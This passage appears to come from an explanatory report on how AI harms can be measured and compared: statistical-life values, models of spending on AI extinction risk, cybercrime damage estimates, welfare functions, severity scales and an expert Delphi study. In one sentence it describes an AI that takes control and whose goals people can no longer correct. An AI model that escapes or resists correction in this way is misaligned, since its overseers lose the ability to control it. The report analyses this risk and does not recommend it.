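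Reporting each group's rate beside the gap gives the most benefit for the effort. The town could then see that Y is worse than X for both groups. Developers could also make levelling down harder by adding a limit to the fairness rule. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality between groups with a baseline for each group. For X, the baseline for group A would be its present 10 harms, so the developer could close the gap only by bringing group B down to 10. If that were impossible, the town would have to decide which condition to relax.

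Finer figures need more data or more time. Pooling ten years of records would give the auditor ten times as many cases as a single year, but by then the developer may have replaced the system. Records that follow people over time and list their race, sex and age also threaten their privacy, especially when a cell contains only three people.

No breakdown of past records would help with Z, because every cell contains a zero until the disaster happens. The town can learn of the danger only if someone estimates the 1 in 20 chance.

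## Can AI harms be added up in money?

The town choosing between Systems X, Y and Z could add up harms only because every harm in that example was equally serious. A lost job, a missed diagnosis and a ransom payment have no natural common unit, so economists usually convert such harms into money. They have long put a money value on small risks of death. In 2025 researchers used related methods to estimate how much to spend on preventing extinction from AI, what AI adds to cybercrime, and what a biased system could cost the company that runs it.

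### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people each face an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying next year, and each would pay $100 to get rid of it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. American agencies use about that figure, or more, when they write safety rules.

Economists often infer the figure from wages. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year for an extra $1,000 in pay, the implied value is

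$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

They also look at what people pay for safer products, or ask them in surveys. Each of these methods has problems. Dangerous jobs are often unpleasant in other ways, workers may not know the risk, and people with few alternatives may accept the risk for very little extra pay.

The $10 million figure is meant for decisions that slightly change the risk of death for many people, when nobody knows whom the decision will save. By this standard, a safety rule that costs $50 million is worth having if it prevents ten deaths but not if it prevents two. The figure is not the price of a particular person's life. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would almost certainly refuse $10 million to die tomorrow, and rescuers don't abandon a trapped miner when the cost reaches $10 million.

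### How much to spend on preventing extinction

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, applies the same figure to AI. To avoid a 1% risk of death, a person should be willing to pay

1% × $10 million = $100,000

The payment is more than a year's output per person, since American GDP is about $85,000 per person. But it protects all of a person's remaining life, perhaps 40 years or more. Spread over 20 years, it is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he grants that 4% was not necessarily the right amount.

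What people would pay to remove a risk is more than they should spend if the spending doesn't remove it. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety. They should keep spending on safety until the last dollar does them only as much good as a dollar of consumption would, which leads to this condition:

s ÷ (1 − s) = e × d × v

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, d is the risk of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. The effectiveness of spending is e, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries inputs that he considers low, with e at 0.01 and a 1% risk:

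0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

That is about 1.8% of GDP. The formula multiplies its inputs, so halving any of them roughly halves the answer. The least certain input is e, since nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research reduces the chance of extinction.

To find the best amount directly, Jones has to assume how the risk falls as spending grows. In his baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This is far above 1.8% mainly because the baseline assumes that spending is more effective. At the 15.8% level, raising spending by 1% would reduce the risk by about 0.27%, rather than 0.01%.

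| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Value of a life is $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | About 6% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | About 7% |
| Risk arrives after 5 years, not 10 | 16.9% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% |
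| Future people count too, in numbers equal to those alive now | 29.5% |

The two approximate figures come from solving Jones's equation with those inputs, and the others are his own.

In some cases the best amount is zero. Jones's approximate test is that spending is not worthwhile if

share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove × years available × value of removing it < 1

The last term, measured in years of GDP, is 0.6 in the baseline, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile. The product would be 0.6 if spending were five times less effective, and 0.3 if the risk were 0.1%. In either case, people should spend nothing.

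Forecasters disagree enough about the risk of extinction from AI to change whether any spending to reduce it is justified. The 2022 tournament's median estimates, spread evenly over the years to 2100, come to about 0.05% a decade for superforecasters and 0.4% for AI experts. With Jones's other baseline inputs, the superforecasters' estimate justifies no spending, while the experts' justifies more than 5% of GDP a year.

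Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he chose, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the rest. These shares depend on the ranges, and a sceptic would not accept them as the odds that spending is worthwhile, because half the simulations use a risk above 1% and very few use one as low as 1 in 10,000. The January 2025 draft describes spending at least 1% of GDP as "optimal" in most scenarios. In the later working paper, Jones writes more cautiously that such spending "can be justified".

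### Weighing extinction against growth

Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider not building it. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. They ask how much of this risk a planner who wants the best for everyone would accept in return for much faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid it.

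They find that the planner would pay a lot even if the risk is low, and might prefer not to develop the technology if nobody can reduce the risk to zero. They conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. This agrees with Jones's main result, but the two papers don't independently confirm each other, because in both, extinction deprives people of a future worth far more to them than a little extra consumption today.

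The conclusion about whether to build the technology depends on how much good unlimited wealth could do. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 5 units of welfare, and no amount of wealth could raise it above 6. A planner offered unlimited wealth with a probability p of extinction should accept only if

(1 − p) × 6 > 5

which means a risk below 1 in 6. If there were no ceiling, and wealth could make each year worth 500 units, the same reasoning would justify accepting a risk of almost 99%. Growiec and Prettner treat the case without a ceiling as an unrealistic exception. Even then, they find, the planner would pay a remarkable amount to reduce the risk.

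Growiec and Prettner also differ from Jones on timing. Jones assumes extinction either happens at the end of a set period or not at all. They also allow for an AI system that takes control with good intentions but causes a disaster later, because its goals no longer suit people and nobody can correct them.

### What AI adds to the cost of cybercrime

Cybercrime is a better-documented harm, with real victims and bills. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Each multiplies four factors:

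annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

Their worked example is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They consider groups of about ten criminals who attack small and medium-sized companies, in a world where AI gives attackers no real help:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

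The damage figure combines about $650,000 in recovery costs with an average ransom of $165,000, assuming that 30% of victims pay $550,000 each. The number of groups is much less certain. Murray and colleagues began with about 700 criminals and gangs who use ransomware supplied by others, and assumed that 200 were groups of the right size. They then estimated how many of these attack companies this small, how many both steal and lock files, and how many break in through a software flaw. That left about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

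Experts then estimate how AI would change each factor. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a single step, creating malware. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles ranked by how long the fastest human team needed. For each of five puzzles, cybersecurity experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve and estimated a criminal group's chance of success with that model's help. The chance of success without AI was 25%. The experts estimated 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers left out answers from two participants who had misunderstood the question.

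The nine-model study used two capability benchmarks, Cybench and one based on real software flaws. Some benchmarks of this kind fit the factors poorly. For instance, neither tests skill at negotiating a ransom, but the researchers still used Cybench scores to estimate how AI would affect payments.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware against smaller companies. Nine experts took part, answering in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight models, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare the two groups. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as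 the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the simulated ones. If the same bias affects the other eight models, their results are much too low.

AI at the level of October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine models. It lowered expected damage in the models of state espionage and of ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, who thought AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and tended to give narrower ranges that left out some of the worst outcomes. For ransomware against smaller companies, the most likely annual damage was about $103 million, based on the simulated experts' estimates, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that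 could solve every task in the benchmarks, the most likely figure rose to about $196 million. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The models assume that criminals have full access to an AI model's abilities, and they don't include better defences.

The method handles rare disasters even less well. The experts estimated average damage and their uncertainty about it, but a few enormous attacks could account for much of the true average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people are bad at judging such extremes by intuition, and suggest modelling these attacks separately and reporting the probability that damage exceeds a given amount.

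The models also count only economic losses. Murray and colleagues accept that attacks on infrastructure can kill people, but include no monetary value for those deaths. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) intend the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks. They do not claim that it works for harms that spread gradually through society, such as disruption to jobs.

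### Putting a price on discrimination

In finance, value at risk is a loss that a business should exceed only rarely. If a bank's annual value at risk is $1 million at the 95% level, it has a 5% chance of losing more than that in a year. Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, proposes a version for fairness. Enríquez considers the harm a violation does to people's rights too difficult to measure directly, so the method uses a prediction of what regulators would fine the company. Enríquez reasons that regulators must estimate the harm to people when they set a fine.

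In one example, criminals tamper with a company's data so that its AI system favours men over women. Enríquez assumes one to ten attempted attacks a year, lost productivity of $1,000 to $8,000 each time, and probable fines of $4,000 to $14,000. In 1,000 simulated years, the average loss was $55,884 and the value at risk was $81,589.

That second figure is lower than the 95% level for all the simulated years, because Enríquez removed the best and worst tenths of them before calculating it. About 14% of all the years had a larger loss. Removing the worst years also defeats much of the purpose of the measure, which is meant to show how large losses could be in such years.

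The method measures exposure to fines. The example has no term for women who lose jobs or promotions because of the altered system. If regulators stopped pursuing such cases, as the US employment commission did with complaints based only on disparate impact, the value at risk would fall even though the system treated women no better. The figure could still help a compliance officer argue for a bigger budget. It would track harm to people only if regulators found most violations and set fines in proportion to the damage.

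Even if an analyst prices the harm to applicants directly, the total can miss a disparity entirely, because one group's gain can offset another group's loss. Suppose a biased hiring tool rejects three women for jobs that were each worth $20,000 more to them than their next best option. Together, the women lose $60,000. If the employer gives the same jobs to three men who each gain $20,000, the net loss is zero.

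### Whose money counts, and how much

People pay for safety out of their own income, so values based on what they would pay are lower in poorer places. Suppose average income in a country is a tenth of America's, and the value of a statistical life falls in proportion, from $10 million to $1 million. An AI failure that killed 1,000 people there would then count the same as one that killed 100 Americans. Within the United States, agencies avoid this problem by using the average American's figure for everyone. Using one figure worldwide would count deaths equally, but other losses, such as lost wages, would still count for less in poorer countries.

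Economists can correct for income by giving more weight to a poorer person's dollars. If a 1% change in income matters equally to everyone, a dollar matters ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. The $1 million value of the poorer person's life then counts as $10 million, the same as the American's. But someone has to choose how steeply the weights rise as income falls. If the weight for a tenth of the income were 100 instead of 10, the poorer person's death would count as ten times worse than the American's. Weights can also reveal the disparity in the hiring example if the three women are poorer than the three men, because the women's losses then outweigh the men's gains. If their incomes were equal, the weighted total would still be zero.

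### From small risks to the end of everyone

Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death can't necessarily pay $1 million to avoid a 1 in 10 risk. Values inferred from small risks may therefore exaggerate what people could spend to avoid large ones. Jones's full model partly accounts for this, because each dollar spent on safety leaves less to live on and makes the next one harder to give up. A rough version of his formula that ignores this effect gives baseline safety spending of 40% of GDP, compared with 15.8% when he includes it.

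Extinction also differs from a large number of separate deaths because it would leave no survivors and no later generations. A wage survey of builders can't measure what that loss is worth. Jones replies that his baseline counts only people's concern for their own lives, so adding any value for future people would strengthen the case for spending. His reply works for deciding whether to spend more than today, but it doesn't put a value on the future. His 29.5% figure comes from counting only as many future people as are alive now.

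Economists usually discount future harms, giving them less weight the later they occur. At Jones's rate of 1% a year, a harm in ten years counts for 90% of its full amount, and at 5% it counts for 60%. For a harm a century away, the figures are 37% and 0.6%. The choice of rate therefore makes a modest difference for a risk in the next decade but can determine the result for one in the next century. Critics object that a death in 2126 is no less bad than one today. Defenders can reply that money set aside now can grow and that some other disaster might happen first. Both points can justify some discounting of costs, but neither makes a later death matter less in itself.

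### Rights and false precision

If a discriminatory tool saves an employer $1 million and costs applicants $900,000, a simple comparison of money favours using it. People who object on grounds of rights or dignity would say that the employer may not make that trade, however much it saves. One reply is to treat rights as limits and compare costs only among the options that respect them. Courts also award money for lost limbs without implying that anyone may injure another person if they pay for it. These are sensible ways to use money, but some other standard has to identify the wrong first.

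A figure such as $102 million looks more exact than the guesses behind it. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. Their long list of assumptions supports this argument, since a critic who thinks there are 40 ransomware groups instead of ten can change that number and see the estimated damage quadruple. Readers lose this benefit if a headline repeats only the total.

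The same is true of the hospital's expected harm. At $10 million a life, the 7 expected deaths a month come to $70 million, but only $50 million of that can be checked against patient records. Anyone who reports the total should therefore show the two parts separately.

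## Could a welfare measure or a shared severity scale cover both kinds of harm?

A social welfare function turns the well-being of everyone affected into one score, so people can rank outcomes without pricing each harm in money. A severity scale sorts different kinds of harm into levels, such as minor or catastrophic. Either could in principle cover both a biased hiring tool and a global disaster, but each depends on value judgements that more data would not settle.

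### Concern for the worse-off

Suppose one policy leaves two people with well-being of 10 and 4, and another leaves both with 6. The first policy has the higher total, and the second is more equal. Alpha-fairness is a family of welfare functions in which a number, α, sets how much extra weight goes to people who are worse off. If u₁, u₂ and so on are people's levels of well-being,

welfare = (u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + …) ÷ (1 − α)

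When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists add up the natural logarithms of the levels instead.

| α | Welfare of (10, 4) | Welfare of (6, 6) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 12 | (10, 4) |
| 1 | 3.69 | 3.58 | (10, 4) |
| 2 | −0.350 | −0.333 | (6, 6) |

The ranking switches when α is about 1.5. When α is 1, a small gain counts 2.5 times as much for the person at 4 as for the person at 10, and when α is 2, it counts 6.25 times as much. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Levelling down can narrow a gap between groups, but lowering anyone's well-being can't raise the welfare score.

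The formula works only if every level is above zero. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) suggests adding the same amount to everyone's level if necessary, but this can change the ranking. If both people in the example start with 10 more, the choice is between (20, 14) and (16, 16), and the first policy ranks higher even when α is 2. The zero point matters most for deaths. With α at 2, a death that counts as almost zero well-being can outweigh any benefit to everyone else. An analyst who compares refused loans with deaths therefore has to choose a zero point without any measurement that shows which choice is right.

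### When does welfare justify parity?

Chen, Hooker and Leben use these functions to test definitions of fairness. In their model, an institution can select a fixed number of people, and each person selected gains some benefit on top of a starting level of well-being. To maximise welfare, the institution picks the people whose selection would raise the score most. Suppose one loan applicant is at 10 and would gain 3, while another is at 4 and would gain 2. The first applicant should get the loan if α is 0, but the second should if α is 1. In that case, lending to the second raises the score by ln(6/4), or 0.41, while lending to the first raises it by ln(13/10), or 0.26.

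This rule sometimes leads to demographic parity, or equal selection rates. In one scenario, a disadvantaged group benefits somewhat less from job interviews, and the employer interviews 60% of all applicants. Selection rates are equal when α is 0.833. When α is 1, a widely used standard, the employer should select the disadvantaged group at a higher rate. Anyone who defends parity on welfare grounds therefore has to explain why concern for the worse-off should stop at an α of 0.833.

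Parity can also do harm. In another scenario, a third of the disadvantaged group would be worse off with a mortgage, for instance because they would fall behind on payments and face eviction. If the bank has to approve 80% of all applicants, no value of α justifies equal approval rates.

The other definitions get less support. Chen and colleagues use a version of equalized odds that compares how often qualified people in each group are selected. If there are exactly as many places as qualified people, this version holds only when the institution selects all the qualified people and nobody else, so it requires nothing beyond accuracy. When there are fewer places than qualified people, it can follow from a lower α than demographic parity usually needs, and predictive parity is almost automatic because nearly everyone selected in either group is qualified. Predictive parity becomes informative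 when an institution selects more people than are qualified, which Chen and colleagues think might happen with parole.

These results about equalized odds and predictive parity assume that the institution selects qualified people first within each group. A score like COMPAS makes too many mistakes to meet that assumption, so the results don't settle the dispute over COMPAS. The finding about demographic parity is more useful because it depends on how much people gain or lose from a decision, which the standard metrics leave out.

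Another advantage of a welfare function, Chen and Hooker (2022) point out in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, is that it covers every individual, so nobody has to decide in advance which groups to protect. But a bank using one would need to know how much a loan would improve each applicant's life. Chen and Hooker suggest approximating this by multiplying the size of the loan by the probability that the applicant will repay it. On that measure, a $400,000 loan does twice as much good as an equally safe $200,000 loan, even if the smaller one goes to a family with nowhere to live.

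### Prospects and final outcomes

Risk makes it harder to apply a welfare function, because an analyst can judge either people's prospects or how their lives turn out. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave a reason to care about prospects. If one of two people must get the worse result, tossing a coin seems fairer than picking one of them, although the outcome is just as unequal.

Two people, Ann and Ben, face three options. In the first, Ann gets a well-being of 10 and Ben gets 4 for certain. In the second, a coin flip decides who gets 10 and who gets 4. In the third, a coin flip decides whether both get 10 or both get 4. Each score below is the level of well-being that would be as good as the option if both people had it, when α is 2.

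| Option | Average well-being (Ann, Ben) | Score for prospects | Score for final outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets 10, Ben gets 4 | (10, 4) | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Coin decides who gets 10 | (7, 7) | 7 | 5.7 |
| Coin decides for both together | (7, 7) | 7 | 7 |

An analyst can judge people's prospects by averaging each person's well-being across the possible outcomes and then measuring inequality between those averages. Another method, which the economist Marc Fleurbaey has defended, judges final outcomes by scoring each possible outcome for inequality and then averaging the scores. If a fair coin toss decides which of two people ends up with a well-being of 10 and which with 4, the first method finds no inequality because their prospects are the same, while the second counts the gap that will exist however the coin lands.

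The two approaches can rank options in opposite order. If the shared result were 9 or 4 instead of 10 or 4, it would score 6.5 on either approach. The coin that separates Ann and Ben would rank above it when judged by prospects, with a score of 7, but below it when judged by final outcomes, with a score of 5.7. A third method averages the alpha-fairness score itself over the possible results, and it gives all three options in the table the same score of −0.35.

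A catastrophe that strikes everyone leaves no inequality, so judging final outcomes makes it look better than a harm that strikes each person separately with the same probability. That seems wrong for a disaster that kills everyone, because it would also prevent later generations from existing. None of the three methods counts that loss unless the analyst includes people who have not been born. Chen and colleagues judge prospects by applying their function to expected well-being. Their approach would give the town's System Z, which has a 1 in 20 chance of harming everyone at once, the same score as a system that gave each person a separate 1 in 20 chance of harm.

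### Thirteen kinds of harm on five levels

A severity scale requires less information because a rater needs only a description of what happened. The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies one to about 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 types of harm, each with five severity levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the types, including physical harm, financial loss, differential treatment and loss of privacy, come from work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The tracker adds psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which concerns what people know and believe.

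A language model does the rating. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes an early version that he developed. The model first summarised the reports and identified the harms. It then rated each harm in a separate step, without seeing the reports' commentary, because the commentary had led to errors. In spot checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels for about 20% of incidents. Disagreement was more common for harms described in words than for those measured in numbers. A likely reason, given in CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, is that tangible harm is easier to detect and produces more consistent data.

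It is unclear how much the ratings have improved. According to the *Harm Taxonomy*, the model now agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article reporting this has not been published yet. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* says nobody has completed a systematic validation study. Both pages advise readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative.

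Better ratings would not remove the scale's other limits. The scale covers single incidents, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. As *AI Harmonics* (2025) points out, the ratings don't specify which groups an incident affected. A biased hiring tool can get a high rating for differential treatment, but nobody could calculate a disparity from that rating.

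### What 272 experts expected by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* applies a similar scale to future harms. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The 24 risks ranged from unfair discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

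For each risk, experts divided 100 points among the five levels to show how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years. The scale covered ten types of harm, four of which appear below in shortened form.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias | At most a contained breach of basic data |
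| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Larger breach, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy |
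| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if no new safeguards are added. These include the five below, which had the highest average severity. The last column is for a scenario with "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

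| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with safeguards, and no risk fell below 5%. The fall from 21.5% to 12% measures how much the experts expected safeguards in general to help, not the effect of any particular policy. The experts were given only a short description of safeguards, so one may have imagined voluntary tests and another strict licensing.

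These percentages cannot simply be added together. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If a single event would set off all of them, that chance would be 10%. The study did not collect estimates of the combined probability.

The estimates may also be too high. Some participants nominated themselves, all rated risks in their own specialities, and the researchers chose them for their knowledge of AI risks rather than for a record of accurate forecasts. The estimates are much higher than the LEAP panel's forecasts for 2030, partly because LEAP's definition of a catastrophe requires about 800 times as many deaths as the Delphi study's threshold. A disaster could also meet the Delphi threshold without any deaths.

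### What makes two catastrophes equal?

If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the highest severity level that any type reached, according to MIT FutureTech, which ran the study. A 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks could therefore mean mostly engineered diseases to one expert and mostly financial losses to another. After a trial with six experts, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year.

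The thresholds for deaths and financial loss are far from equal in money. At $10 million for each statistical life, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. At the same rate, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, which count only as "severe". The researchers also suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

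Mylius, whose scale the study partly adapted, explicitly does not claim that a level means the same thing for different types of harm. His ratings work without that claim as long as readers compare only harms of the same type, such as one privacy harm with another. The study's rule of taking the highest level does require levels to mean the same thing across types, because under that rule a global loss of privacy is enough to make a risk catastrophic, just as a million deaths would be.

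Severity scales differ in where they divide one level from the next. An older scale in the AI Incident Database classes an incident that kills a small number of people as "severe", the second-highest of its five main levels. The Delphi study puts such an incident one level lower. Neither choice is a mistake, but a count of "severe" incidents depends on the scale.

Averaging the levels also hides large differences in expected deaths. The study numbers the levels from 1 to 5 and ranks the risks by their mean. An expert who is certain of substantial harm produces a mean of 3, and so does one who gives even odds to negligible and catastrophic harm. The first expects at most 99 deaths and the second at least 500,000. This helps explain why false information has nearly the same mean (3.44) as weapons and cyberattacks (3.49), although its chance of catastrophe is much lower.

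A small team of researchers decided what each level would contain, drawing on earlier frameworks and the six-expert trial. The panel judged AI users and the general public to be among the people most vulnerable to AI risks, but the researchers did not ask either group how to weigh privacy against deaths. The researchers suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a scale. It would be more useful if it also included people outside the profession, because expertise in AI doesn't give anyone special authority on how bad it is to live under surveillance.

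### Can some harms not be compared at all?

Some philosophers would say that even a perfectly representative panel could not fix the scale, because certain harms have no common measure. Joseph Raz and others support this view with a test. Suppose a global loss of privacy seems neither better nor worse than a million deaths. If the two were equally bad, a million and one deaths should be worse than the loss of privacy. Yet most people still could not say which was worse, which suggests that the original two harms were not equally bad.

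The test is not conclusive, because people may be unable to see a difference that exists. Someone who can't tell which of two jars holds more beans still won't be able to tell after one bean is added to one of them, even though the numbers of beans can be compared.

A more practical reply is that people compare such harms anyway when they make decisions. If a government spends $900 million on preventing AI-assisted attacks and $100 million on protecting privacy, it has made a trade-off, whether or not its ministers think the two harms can be compared. But this doesn't show that the ministers ranked one harm above the other, because they may have split the money out of habit or to keep a coalition together.

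Failing to compare harms of the same kind can also waste lives. If a government spends $50 million per death prevented in one programme and turns down another that would prevent deaths for $1 million each, moving $50 million to the second programme would prevent 49 more deaths. Waste can't be proved this way when one programme protects lives and the other protects privacy. The practical reply therefore gives governments a reason to state their trade-offs openly, but little reason to adopt a scale that researchers fixed in advance.

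### Several measures side by side

A government can often choose between policies without a complete ranking of harms. If one plan prevents more deaths and more privacy breaches than another at the same cost, it is better however people weigh the two. Even when the figures point in different directions, an analyst can work out which weights would change the answer. Suppose Plan A prevents 20 deaths and 1,000 serious privacy breaches, while Plan B prevents 15 deaths and 4,000 breaches. Plan A prevents five more deaths and Plan B prevents 3,000 more breaches:

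3,000 ÷ 5 = 600 breaches per death

Anyone who thinks preventing a death matters more than preventing 600 breaches should choose Plan A. Someone who equates a death with 1,000 breaches and someone who equates it with 100,000 can therefore agree on the plan without settling their disagreement. Someone who equates it with 300 should choose Plan B, and everyone can see that this weighting is the reason.

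A single index can hide this kind of information. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) summarises the MIT tracker's ratings of 1,498 incidents in two ways. The first measure rises as more incidents receive high ratings. For direct harm, malicious content ranked highest of ten types, at 0.359, and environmental damage ranked lowest, at 0.250. The second measure combines ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, and shows how heavily incidents cluster at particular levels. Environmental damage ranked highest on this measure, at 0.461, and malicious content ranked lowest.

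Environmental damage came first because nearly every incident had the lowest rating for it. If every incident had that rating, the second measure would be 0.462. Giudici and colleagues suggest that the types of harm at the top of this list may deserve closer examination, but they warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity. The warning matters more here, because an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reported only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage.

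The Delphi panel nevertheless gave environmental harm a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic even with safeguards. One expert attributed the risk to the energy and resources that data centres and large models consume, which an incident database would hardly record. Readers would probably dismiss the risk if they saw only the incident count, but might assume that a record of serious incidents supported the forecast if they saw only that. Printing the number of incidents at each level beside the forecast would prevent both mistakes.

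When several measures are reported, a company can advertise whichever figure makes its product look best. Regulators could limit this by setting the list of measures before anyone sees the results and requiring companies to publish all of them together.
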